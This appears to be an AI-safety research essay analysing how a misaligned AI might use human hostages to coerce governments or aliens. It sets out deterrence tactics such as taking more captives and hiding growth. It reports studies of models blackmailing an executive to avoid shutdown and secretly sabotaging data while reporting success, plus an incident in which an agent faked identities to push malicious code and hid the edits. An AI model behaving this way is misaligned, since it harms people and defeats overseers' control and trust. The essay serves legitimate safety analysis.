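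Bombing campaigns are evidence of how governments respond when an enemy is already killing civilians. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape argues that attacks on civilians rarely make a government give in, and that bombing works better when it convinces leaders they can't achieve their military aims. He attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 mainly to its hopeless military position, though historians still argue about how much the atomic bombs contributed. If governments can endure the deaths of many of their own citizens, they may well endure the deaths of foreigners.

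### Captives in the line of fire

Closer human cases come from wars in which one side occupied a country that the other wanted to free. After Germany and its allies occupied Greece in 1941, Britain blockaded it, and a famine followed that killed, by some estimates, 300,000 people. In 1942 Britain relented and let in grain. Two years later, the Allies bombed French railways to prepare for the Normandy landings, knowing that this would kill many French civilians. Churchill wanted to keep the deaths below 10,000, but Roosevelt refused to restrict his commanders. In both cases, the Allies faced much the same choice as they would have with hostages, between protecting civilians and fighting their captor, although Germany hadn't made these civilians' lives conditional on what the Allies did.

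Some captors have used people as shields. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq held foreigners at sites that the American-led coalition might bomb. The coalition kept preparing for war, Iraq released the foreigners in December, and the bombing began the next month. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State stopped civilians from leaving Mosul, and Iraqi forces and their allies recaptured the city in fighting that killed thousands of those civilians.

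Bosnian Serb forces did better for a while in 1995, when they responded to NATO air strikes by seizing several hundred United Nations peacekeepers and chaining some of them up at likely targets. The strikes stopped, but NATO began a much larger bombing campaign that August, when the peacekeepers were no longer so exposed. The tactic had worked while the captors held people whose own governments had to approve the strikes.

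Attackers have often accepted civilian deaths, but these examples probably make human shields look less effective than they are, because historians have less to write about when shields deter an attack. No captor has ever held close to fifty million people as shields, so governments might also hesitate much longer than they did over Mosul.

### Waiting and striking

An AI that grows stronger every month gives governments a reason to attack early, even if this kills the captives. Suppose a strike would certainly destroy the AI and kill all fifty million of them, while a full takeover would kill half of the world's eight billion people, which is close to Greenblatt's expected toll. If governments care only about the number of deaths, they should strike once waiting carries more than this chance of a full takeover:

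50 million / 4 billion = 1.25 per cent

If waiting carries a 1 per cent chance of a takeover, the expected toll is 40 million deaths, and governments should hold back. The expected toll rises to 200 million at 5 per cent and 800 million at 20 per cent.

More realistically, a strike might fail, and the chance of failure might grow while governments negotiate. Suppose this chance rises by 5 percentage points a month, and a failed strike leads to a takeover that kills half the people outside the region. Waiting a month then adds about 200 million expected deaths. Negotiations that were certain to free all the captives within the month would save only 50 million people. If negotiations had a one in five chance of success, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a failed strike rose by less than about 0.25 percentage points a month.

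The AI could respond by taking more hostages. With 500 million captives, it could deter a strike until its chance of taking over reached 12.5 per cent instead of 1.25 per cent. It could also hide how fast it was growing, or it could accept a limit on its hardware. If governments could check that it was keeping to the limit, this would give them a better reason to wait than any threat.

But early attacks depend on forecasts, which may be badly wrong. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal. Truman and Eisenhower rejected the idea, and the nuclear war that its supporters feared never came. Governments facing an AI would have less experience to guide them, and a strike might provoke the AI into using a weapon it would otherwise have held back.

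The AI might also gain capabilities more slowly than people fear. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an escaped AI that hasn't built a more capable successor because it considers this too risky. One reason is that it would have to solve the alignment problem to make sure the successor shared its goals. If it never solved that problem, governments would have much more time to free its captives.

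Governments may not know when to strike. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) compares losing control of an AI to going bankrupt, which happens gradually and then suddenly. A region might depend on an AI for its food and power for years before anyone thought of its residents as captives.

### Whose citizens are they?

Governments that agree about the danger may still disagree about the captives. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each, and all fifty million captives are citizens of the first. Each government gives a foreigner's life a tenth of the weight it gives a citizen's. A takeover that kills half of everyone is then equally bad for both:

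50 million + 0.1 × 3.95 billion = 445 million

The first government considers a strike that kills the captives as bad as losing 50 million of its citizens, while the second considers it as bad as losing 5 million. If the strike is certain to destroy the AI, the first should attack once waiting carries more than about an 11 per cent chance of a takeover, and the second once that chance passes about 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the second government wants to attack and the first wants it to stop. These weights are invented, but governments disagreed in a similar way over Bosnia. Britain and France had peacekeepers there and were warier of air strikes than the United States, which had no ground troops there.

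An AI would protect itself best by holding citizens of every country that could attack it. A large international city might therefore be more useful to it than a whole province of people from one country. The AI could also offer to send one government's citizens home if that government stayed neutral, and then use the remaining captives to threaten the others.

A joint refusal to supply the AI with chips would be hard to maintain because the government whose citizens were captive would be the most tempted to break it. Other governments could make the temptation easier to resist by promising to share the losses, for example by evacuating the captives' relatives or rebuilding the region. They could also threaten to punish any government that gave in, but they would then be punishing a country for trying to save its own people.

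A promise by most governments not to attack might not protect the AI much. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines extreme measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone, including a worldwide Internet shutdown and a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics. If any one government could do this, the AI would have to deter all of them. But Gruetzemacher thinks that no country could contain a widely distributed AI alone without violating other countries' sovereignty.

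### Plans for losing control of an AI

The response plans researchers published in 2025 and 2026 mainly cover how to detect, contain and survive an escaped AI, rather than how to bargain with one. Gruetzemacher groups hostile AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure, but not by whether they make demands. His proposed responses range from isolating a single system to shutting down power and production across society. He accepts that the most drastic measures would do catastrophic harm, probably affecting billions of people who depend on medical care, food and water, but would use them to prevent something worse.

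A government prepared to do this would be hard to coerce with fifty million captives, but Gruetzemacher wants the government to have extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level before it acts. An AI with hostages could exploit the delay by keeping its intentions unclear and arguing that its captives were safe as long as nobody panicked.

Gruetzemacher also suggests that governments should take drastic measures when an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would. Against a hostage-taker, this rule could lead them to act too late. The AI might treat its captives well for years, doing too little damage to trigger a response, while it grew too strong to stop. He reserves the most severe shutdowns for cases where humanity is about to lose power altogether. This is a better test, but it again requires governments to act on a forecast.

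Gruetzemacher's plan is more useful earlier, in the short period he describes after an AI has escaped, when it still depends on computers that the authorities can identify and has not yet spread widely. The AI is unlikely to control a large population at that stage, so acting then would mostly avoid the hostage problem. He borrows his series of increasingly severe responses from nuclear strategy, but he uses it mainly to keep responses proportionate and decide who must approve them, rather than to signal resolve. If the AI already held hostages, governments would also have to consider how it might interpret their actions, because it might harm people after any step that it mistook for the start of an attack.

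Officials could practise responding to such a threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as a committee of the United States National Security Council and had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A version in which the AI held captives and made a demand would test whether participants could agree on an answer, and how much their choice depended on the captives' home country.

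Other proposals aim to make governments less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the systems around AI more resilient and keeping as many long-term options open as possible. Gruetzemacher thinks that better protection for food, medicine and power supplies would make governments more willing to order shutdowns, and that this prospect might deter an AI from trying to take over.

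Resilience could also weaken threats to captives directly. If the AI threatens to cut off a city's electricity unless governments leave its data centres alone, and governments can stop the AI only by cutting off the same electricity, the city may suffer even if the AI doesn't carry out its threat. Local generators would help whether the AI or governments cut the power. Food stores would help too. A region with enough grain for six months could not starve in the first week after governments refused the AI's demands, unless the AI seized the grain, so governments would have more time to attempt a rescue.

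## Could an alien civilization be the one extorted?

After a full takeover, the only target left for a misaligned AI to extort would be an alien civilization. For this to happen, aliens would have to exist within reach, and the AI would have to encounter them as it expanded through space. The aliens would have to care about humans, or about suffering in general. They would also need to have something the AI couldn't take by force, and to prefer giving it up to fighting.

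Suppose the AI thinks a meeting is 50 per cent likely. If there is one, it puts the chance that the aliens care at 10 per cent. If they do, it sees a 50 per cent chance that they hold something it can't take, and if so, a 40 per cent chance that they would rather pay than fight. These invented numbers multiply to 1 per cent, the chance assumed in the earlier example of an AI deciding whether to keep everyone alive. There, keeping people alive was worthwhile if the chance of payment was above 0.1 per cent. One of the four guesses could be almost ten times too high without changing the AI's decision, but if two were that far off, keeping people alive would no longer be worthwhile.

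### When would they meet?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how soon our descendants might meet aliens. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand in every direction at the same speed until they run into one another. These civilizations visibly change the regions they control and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there.

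The model is meant to explain why our civilization appeared so early. If life has to get through n very unlikely steps to produce a technological civilization, the chance that it has done so by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as a middle estimate, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilizations should then appear much later than ours, many of them around small stars that burn for trillions of years. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization that begins in empty space has to begin before then.

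The model's last two parameters are how often grabby civilizations begin and how fast they expand. To estimate the first, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity's date is typical of these civilizations' starting dates. They estimate the second from the fact that we see no such civilizations in the sky. Slow expanders would probably be visible as huge patches, but a frontier moving at more than half the speed of light arrives fairly soon after the first light from it.

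On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the model's galaxy density, each will span roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *scientists model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) rounds this to a billion years. In one scenario, where civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting is one in four within 490 million years and one in a hundred within 19 million years.

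The unlikely steps are the most disputed part of the model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been none, and that humans appeared when they did because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable. The paper doesn't claim to have refuted the older view, which *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends as the simplest explanation of why we see no aliens. The astronomer David Kipping, quoted in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, also objects that planets around small stars may be uninhabitable, in which case our arrival wasn't especially early, and that no experiment could disprove the existence of aliens who travel at almost the speed of light.

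Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out the unlikely steps and gives every galaxy the same constant chance of producing something that spreads. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had produced it. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. So expanding civilizations can't be common unless we live in a gap between them. They could be rarer than this by any amount, though, and the AI might never meet one.

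Whether our own existence tells us anything more depends on a dispute about how to reason from it. One school favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If λ is the rate at which galaxies produce expanding civilizations, and observers like us arise in proportion to it, their number is proportional to

λ × e^(−kλ)

where k is a constant and e^(−kλ) is the share of the universe that nobody has yet overrun. This is largest when kλ = 1, which leaves about 63 per cent of the universe already taken and makes a meeting quite likely. A rival school, as Kipping describes it, would draw almost no conclusion from the fact that we exist in an empty region.

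Aliens might also be closer than they seem. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without visibly changing much, so an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. But a quiet civilization close enough to watch the takeover and strong enough to stop it would already have chosen not to, so the AI could reasonably doubt that it would give up much to save the survivors.

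### What would be left to hold hostage?

After a billion years, or about 40 million human generations, the AI's hostages would be distant descendants of today's people, stored scans of today's people, or minds it had recreated from records. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years, so by then the AI would soon have to move anyone it had left here.

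Human hostages would probably also be far from the negotiations. Suppose the AI and an alien civilization start a billion light-years apart and begin expanding at the same moment, both at three quarters of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, they meet halfway after 667 million years, 500 million light-years from the people on Earth. To have hostages at the frontier, the AI would have to send scans of people out with its probes or transmit them later.

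The AI wouldn't need to run those scans while it waited. In this example, light from the aliens' expansion first reaches the frontier about 95 million years before the meeting, which is enough time to create as many captives as the AI wants.

Aliens would find it even harder than a target on Earth would to tell whether simulated captives feel anything, and they would have no census or family memories to check the AI's story against. An AI could invent a species with a moving history and threaten it instead of humans. Real humans would be better hostages only if the aliens had some independent record of them.

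Aliens who cared about suffering in general might care just as much about victims who weren't human. The AI could then design minds whose suffering would distress the aliens most, and these might well resemble the aliens themselves. After contact, it might even capture some aliens.

### Would the AI sell or threaten?

Aliens might give the AI resources to let humans live well, if they like humans, or to leave humans unharmed, if they hate suffering. Suppose some aliens would give up 10 units of territory for a flourishing human population, and would mind the torment of that population as much as losing 100 units. The AI can get up to 10 units by selling them the flourishing population, and up to 100(q − r) by extortion, where q − r is the credibility of the threat. Extortion therefore gets the AI more territory only if the threat's credibility is above 0.1.

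That may be hard to achieve, because aliens paying a ransom would need to verify more than aliens making a purchase. Buyers have what they paid for once the scans arrive, and may not care whether the AI keeps a copy. If the aliens pay a ransom for the same scans and the AI keeps a copy, the ransom achieves almost nothing, because the AI can still use that copy for torture. To be sure that no torture was going on, the aliens would have to search perhaps a million galaxies.

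The AI can threaten the aliens repeatedly but sell them human scans only once, because aliens with a full set can make all the humans they want. However, extortion gives the aliens a reason to fight, and the two civilizations may share a border for billions of years. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep the peace.

People would benefit from a sale only as far as the aliens' idea of a good human life resembled their own.

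### Bargaining across light-years

A message takes a little over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Delegates could talk without much delay where two frontiers meet, but in the example they would wait a billion years for an answer from home. Each side would have to instruct its delegates, or authorize them to decide for themselves, before it knew anything about the other.

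This could make a commitment race worse. On Earth, an AI might have to cut itself off deliberately from news of the other side's commitments. These distances cut it off whether it wants that or not, and they make it hard to recall a delegate that left with orders never to give in.

Distance also makes the aliens' evidence about the AI out of date. Suppose the AI sends its demand to aliens 10,000 light-years away. By the time their answer arrives, the demand is 20,000 years old. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that something ends the AI's policy, such as a fault or a successor with other goals, the chance that the policy is still in force is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. This reduces the credibility of a threat from 0.3, for example, to about 0.04. Aliens who would lose 20 by complying and 100 if the AI carried out the threat should therefore refuse. An AI that was very good at preserving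 its goals could be more likely to keep its policy, but the aliens would have no recent evidence that it was good at this.

Schelling's tactic of carrying out a threat in small steps would be very slow here, because the AI would have to wait 20,000 years after each step to learn whether it had worked.

A rescue would be no quicker, and the AI could see it coming. A fleet travelling 1,000 light-years at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years, and the light from its launch arrives 1,000 years before it does. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning is about ten years, which is still plenty of time to delete a file or start hurting someone.

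At this distance, the easiest demand for the aliens to meet would be to stay out of some region. They could comply by sending no more ships there, whereas anything they handed over would have to cross that distance.

### Preserving humans to impress someone else

A broader argument is that a misaligned AI should preserve its creators in case it ever meets other powerful observers. Sparing humans would keep the AI's options open and might also show aliens that it can restrain itself and live alongside weaker agents. The argument is meant to work under several theories of rational choice, though not equally well.

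An AI that follows causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. It would spare humans only if it expected to benefit, for example by avoiding punishment from an alien AI that was loyal to its own creators. Evidential decision theory instead favours the act that would be the best news about the world. Sparing humans could be good news because it suggests that similar AIs elsewhere are restrained too. But if ruthless AIs tend to survive, it might also be good news for an AI to learn that it is ruthless.

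The argument is strongest for an AI that follows functional or updateless decision theory. Such an AI chooses as though it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way, so if it wants the AIs it meets to tolerate others, it has a reason to tolerate humans.

An AI that only wants to keep its options open could keep scans of humans in storage. To make a good impression on aliens, it would need the humans to live well and the aliens to be able to tell. The AI could alter people to look contented, but aliens who expected such fakes would ignore the display. Light leaving the Earth carries a record that the AI can't later change, but distant aliens are more likely to notice that something has enclosed the Sun than to see how people are living.

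Sparing humans is also a weak signal of restraint, because it uses so few resources that a ruthless AI would do it too for the sake of its reputation. To stand out, a restrained AI would have to give humans far more than survival requires.

An AI that wants to make a good impression on aliens also has a reason not to use humans as hostages, since it could hardly earn a reputation for kindness to weaker agents by threatening to torture its creators. But it might treat humans well until it knew what kind of aliens it had met, and then decide whether to use humans as hostages.

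### Threats without contact

Some agents can never exchange a signal because the universe is expanding too fast. They might still bargain by acausal trade, in which each acts on its prediction of the other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes this as negotiating and enforcing a deal through mutual simulation, and as probably feasible only for superhuman AIs.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates the idea with two programs running on separate computers in separate rooms. Each cooperates if it can prove, within a set length, that the other will cooperate. Both find a proof and cooperate, although neither has any effect on the other. It is logically impossible for one of these programs to cooperate while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. Unlike distant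 civilizations, however, the programs have each other's exact code.

Suppose a misaligned AI wants paperclips, and an alien far beyond its reach wants humans to live well. The alien makes some paperclips at home if it predicts that the AI will spare humans, and the AI spares humans if it predicts that the alien will make paperclips. Neither ever sees what it gets, so the trade works only if the AI values paperclips it will never own.

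A threat works in the same way. The AI plans to torment humans unless it predicts that the alien will make paperclips, and the alien discovers this plan by simulating the AI. If the AI's prediction is correct with probability a, whatever the alien decides, then q = a and r = 1 − a. The credibility of the threat is

q − r = 2a − 1

With the usual losses of 20 for giving in and 100 if the threat is carried out, the alien should give in if a is above 60 per cent. But this assumes that the alien is sure the AI exists. If it thinks the chance is only one in a thousand, the threat's credibility is only 0.001 even with perfect prediction, and the alien expects to lose only 0.1 by refusing.

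In a large enough universe, AIs like this may exist somewhere however rare they are, so the alien can't dismiss them just because it has never seen one. But it also has to consider every other AI that might exist. One might torment people unless the alien makes paperclips, another might do so unless the alien destroys paperclips, and a third might punish anyone who gives in to threats. If the alien has no idea which kind is most common, it has no reason to obey any of them. This defence is weaker if some demands are much more common than others, and a superhuman AI might be able to work out whether they are.

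The alien could also decline to simulate anyone who might threaten it. An AI that predicted this would gain nothing by making the threat, as with other policies of refusal. Ignoring threats should be easier here than on Earth, because the alien never receives a demand or sees any captives. However, it would lose some acausal trades, and it still couldn't stop an AI that had committed to a threat without checking how anyone would respond.

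The AI also might not carry out its threat. The alien civilization could never see the AI harming people, and later targets might never learn of it either. Carrying out the threat makes sense only for an AI that sticks to the policy that looked best in advance, and the aliens would also have to predict that it would do so.

### Is outside payment too exotic to matter?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from its own concern or from outside incentives. When a reader asked how much each contributed, he tentatively said 60 per cent came from trade and 40 per cent from the AI's own concern. He thinks it very likely that someone with power somewhere cares about things like human survival, because more competent aliens may have solved alignment even if it is very hard.

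Greenblatt also lists a way to influence an AI that doesn't believe in acausal trade. Aliens could simulate many takeovers and reward the simulated AIs that spare their humans. Suppose an AI thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of being in such a simulation, and that the reward would be worth a hundred-thousandth of everything it could gain from a real takeover. The expected reward is ten billionths of that gain, or about ten times what the AI gives up by sparing people. But someone else could run simulations that reward cruelty, and Greenblatt says it is unclear how this would work out.

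Others, including Soares and some of Greenblatt's readers, give these ideas little weight, partly because they start from a different question. Greenblatt asks whether at least a few of a huge number of agents would offer the AI something small in exchange, which sounds likely. Sceptics ask whether a particular AI would meet or imagine the right agent, believe the offer and act on it, which sounds much less likely. Greenblatt grants that the AI would have to care about at least one of these mechanisms, and that this isn't obvious.

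Someone can agree with Greenblatt that aliens might trade for human survival without expecting extortion. Aliens who care only slightly about humans might still offer the AI enough to spare them, because the AI gives up so little by doing so. Threatening the same aliens would gain the AI very little and could start a war over a million galaxies.

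## Do present AI systems make threats or give in to them?

In a 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic, language models threatened a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Each model had access to an invented company's emails, which showed that the company was about to shut the model down and that the executive in charge of the shutdown was having an affair. The model could accept the decision or threaten to expose him. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where an AI that can act on its own takes harmful steps to reach a goal or keep itself running.

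The study tested sixteen models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample of the reasoning that often came before the blackmail. The model, whose goal was to serve American interests, reasoned that it could no longer do so once the company had shut it down. It wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, but decided to use it anyway.

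Kyle is both the target and the victim of this blackmail, so there is no hostage, and the model never had to work out whom somebody else cared about. The result shows that these models can find a damaging secret among ordinary emails and use it to blackmail someone. It doesn't show that they have stable goals they would pursue across situations, let alone goals that holding people hostage would serve.

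### Why did the models do it, and what stopped them?

The model that blackmailed Kyle may have been acting out a story. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but they now mostly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that Claude, faced with something so different, treated the emails as the start of a drama and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

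They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples did at least as well, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

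Later models resorted to blackmail far less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors. Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the test, even without that training. So language models don't inevitably blackmail at high rates. This is only mildly reassuring about the hostage scenario, which assumes an AI whose training has failed. Sonnet 4.5 also shows that training can stop a behaviour in a test without removing the tendency behind it.

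### Is the blackmail test too contrived?

The test gives the model a secret it can use for blackmail, a deadline and few other options. One retrained model listed its options before choosing. It could appeal to the company's leaders, but they had already approved the shutdown. It could try honest persuasion, but a colleague had done so and failed. It could not save itself by technical means because it could only use email. That left blackmail or acceptance, and it chose acceptance. The original rates therefore measure how often models chose blackmail over accepting defeat, not how often they would choose it over a decent alternative.

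Anthropic also wanted the result to be vivid. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the aim was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A scenario built to be memorable is a poor guide to how common the behaviour would be, though that doesn't make the result false.

Models may also realize that they are being tested. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If its conclusions affected its behaviour, tests would understate the danger. But the pattern doesn't always hold. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers in simulated office and laboratory work.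 In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

Lynch and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They went looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so they warn against using the failure rates to rank models. They argue that a concrete example still gives developers something to measure and guard against. For their main examples they chose runs in which the model didn't say it suspected a test, though they admit this can't rule out subtler suspicions.

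None of the four failures is blackmail, and Gemini's sabotage suggests that an AI might not bother with threats if it can get its way in secret. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would notice and restart it, so it replaced the key data with zeros and reported a successful run.

### Threats between simulated governments

Some experiments put models on both sides of a conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model run eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day it could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations that started with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases a country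 used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. They measured how far the models escalated, not whether threats worked.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to that question. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action, then secretly chose their actual one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides could also make conditional threats.

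The models made 285 such threats. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent, and held firm or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude made 34 and was more inclined to act on them, but the two models' success rates were almost the same. Opponents seem to have de-escalated even less often after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

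No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, even when losing badly, though the options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. When models de-escalated, they did so only by fighting less hard.

Whether these models give in to threats therefore depends on what counts as giving in. In the bargaining model, threats were worth making if more than about 12 per cent of targets gave in. The 27 per cent rate of de-escalation is well above that, and de-escalation might satisfy a hostage-taker that only wanted its enemies to hold back. But a hostage-taker that wanted a fifth of another agent's data centres would have got nothing in any of these games. The 27 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

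Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to learn to surrender than to escalate, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game may be a simpler explanation. The side that acts more aggressively in a turn gains territory, and a side with enough territory wins. The rules don't reward saving lives, so a model that backed down to protect its citizens would only fall behind.

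The games also give some evidence on whether models do what they say. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements about three quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude matched its announcement in 84 per cent of its milder moves, when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced in its more aggressive moves. Leskelä's warning about reputations earned at low stakes seems to apply here.

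GPT-5.2's restraint depended on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of games and lost all four it played against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Gemini twice dismissed its warnings as bluffs just before GPT-5.2 made a drastic nuclear move, which a rule simulating accidents then turned into all-out war. A real hostage crisis would probably have deadlines too, so good behaviour in a test without one may be weak evidence of how a model would act in such a crisis.

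Gemini made the threat that most resembles hostage-taking. In a contest over resources, it announced that it would launch its nuclear weapons at the other state's cities unless that state stopped all its operations at once. The target was another AI, GPT-5.2, and the victims would have been the people it was supposed to protect. The threat apparently failed, since GPT-5.2 won both of the games with a deadline that it played in that scenario. But these people weren't captives, and it isn't clear that GPT-5.2 gave their lives any weight.

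No published experiment appears to involve an AI threatening captives to coerce another AI. Researchers could probably adapt Payne's game to test this by letting one side hold part of the other's population and tying the other side's score to how many of those captives survive. His 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about anything but the broadest patterns, and newer models have replaced all three he used.

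There is even less evidence on whether an AI would concede to protect somebody else, such as the user it works for. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes scenarios in which a threatened party must decide whether to concede, sometimes to prevent physical harm to a person, but they are designed to test a defence against threats.

### Pressure on a real person

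In July 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

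In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

The agent pretended that several people wanted the code approved. By AISI's account, it didn't threaten to harm the maintainer for refusing, so this was manipulation rather than extortion. Still, nobody had given it a role to play, as Anthropic had with the blackmailer, or told it to deceive anyone. It chose to manipulate the maintainer because that might help it finish its task.

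AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. The lack of alternatives may have mattered here too, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also went beyond their instructions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Testing before release doesn't reliably catch this sort of behaviour. Anthropic admits in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added to its tests a hacking task that has no permitted solution. Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero for blackmail is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in situations its testers didn't anticipate.

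## Could a surrogate goal turn threats away from humans?

A misaligned AI threatens people because its target cares about them, so the target might protect them by caring just as much about something harmless. The designers of an aligned AI could give it a surrogate goal, such as a strong aversion to other agents burning money to pressure it. (Money can stand for anything the misaligned AI values, including its own hardware.) A misaligned AI that wanted a fifth of the aligned AI's data centres could then threaten to burn money, which would be as likely to work as threatening to starve fifty million people. If the aligned AI refused and the misaligned AI carried out its threat, it would burn the money and leave the people unharmed.

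Baumann explains the idea with Alice, who cares most about staying alive. She decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. The new goal doesn't help her resist extortion, so she may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat by making a harmless sphere instead of killing her.

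Suppose that 20 per cent of targets pay, that the AI carries out its threat after 30 per cent of refusals, and that it always spares the hostages after payment. With the usual losses of 20 for paying and 100 for the harm, a target's expected loss from each threat is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 4 + 24 = 28

If the AI aims every threat at the surrogate goal, the 24 disappears and the expected loss falls to 4, all of it ransom. If it redirects only half of its threats, the expected loss is 16. These figures measure losses by the values of the people who designed the target's AI. But that AI has to mind the burnt money as much as it would mind the starvation, or it would have no reason to pay.

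### What kind of goal would work?

Baumann's requirements mostly follow from the fact that the threatener chooses what to threaten. If threats to burn money worked less well than threats against people, the misaligned AI would keep threatening people. It might also punish the designers for adding the surrogate goal. The designers don't care about burnt money when they are deciding whether to add the goal, so the punishment would have to fall on people. If threats to burn money worked much better, extortion would become more profitable. Baumann therefore wants a goal that leaves the threatener no worse off and hardly any better off. He admits that this is difficult. For example, if the surrogate goal concerned platinum spheres, a new mine could suddenly make them cheap. One solution might be a rule that picks a different surrogate as circumstances change.

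The misaligned AI also has to believe that its target really cares about the surrogate goal. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a strong reason to hide it, so she should announce the change before she makes it. This is easier for designers of an AI, who can build the goal in from the start.

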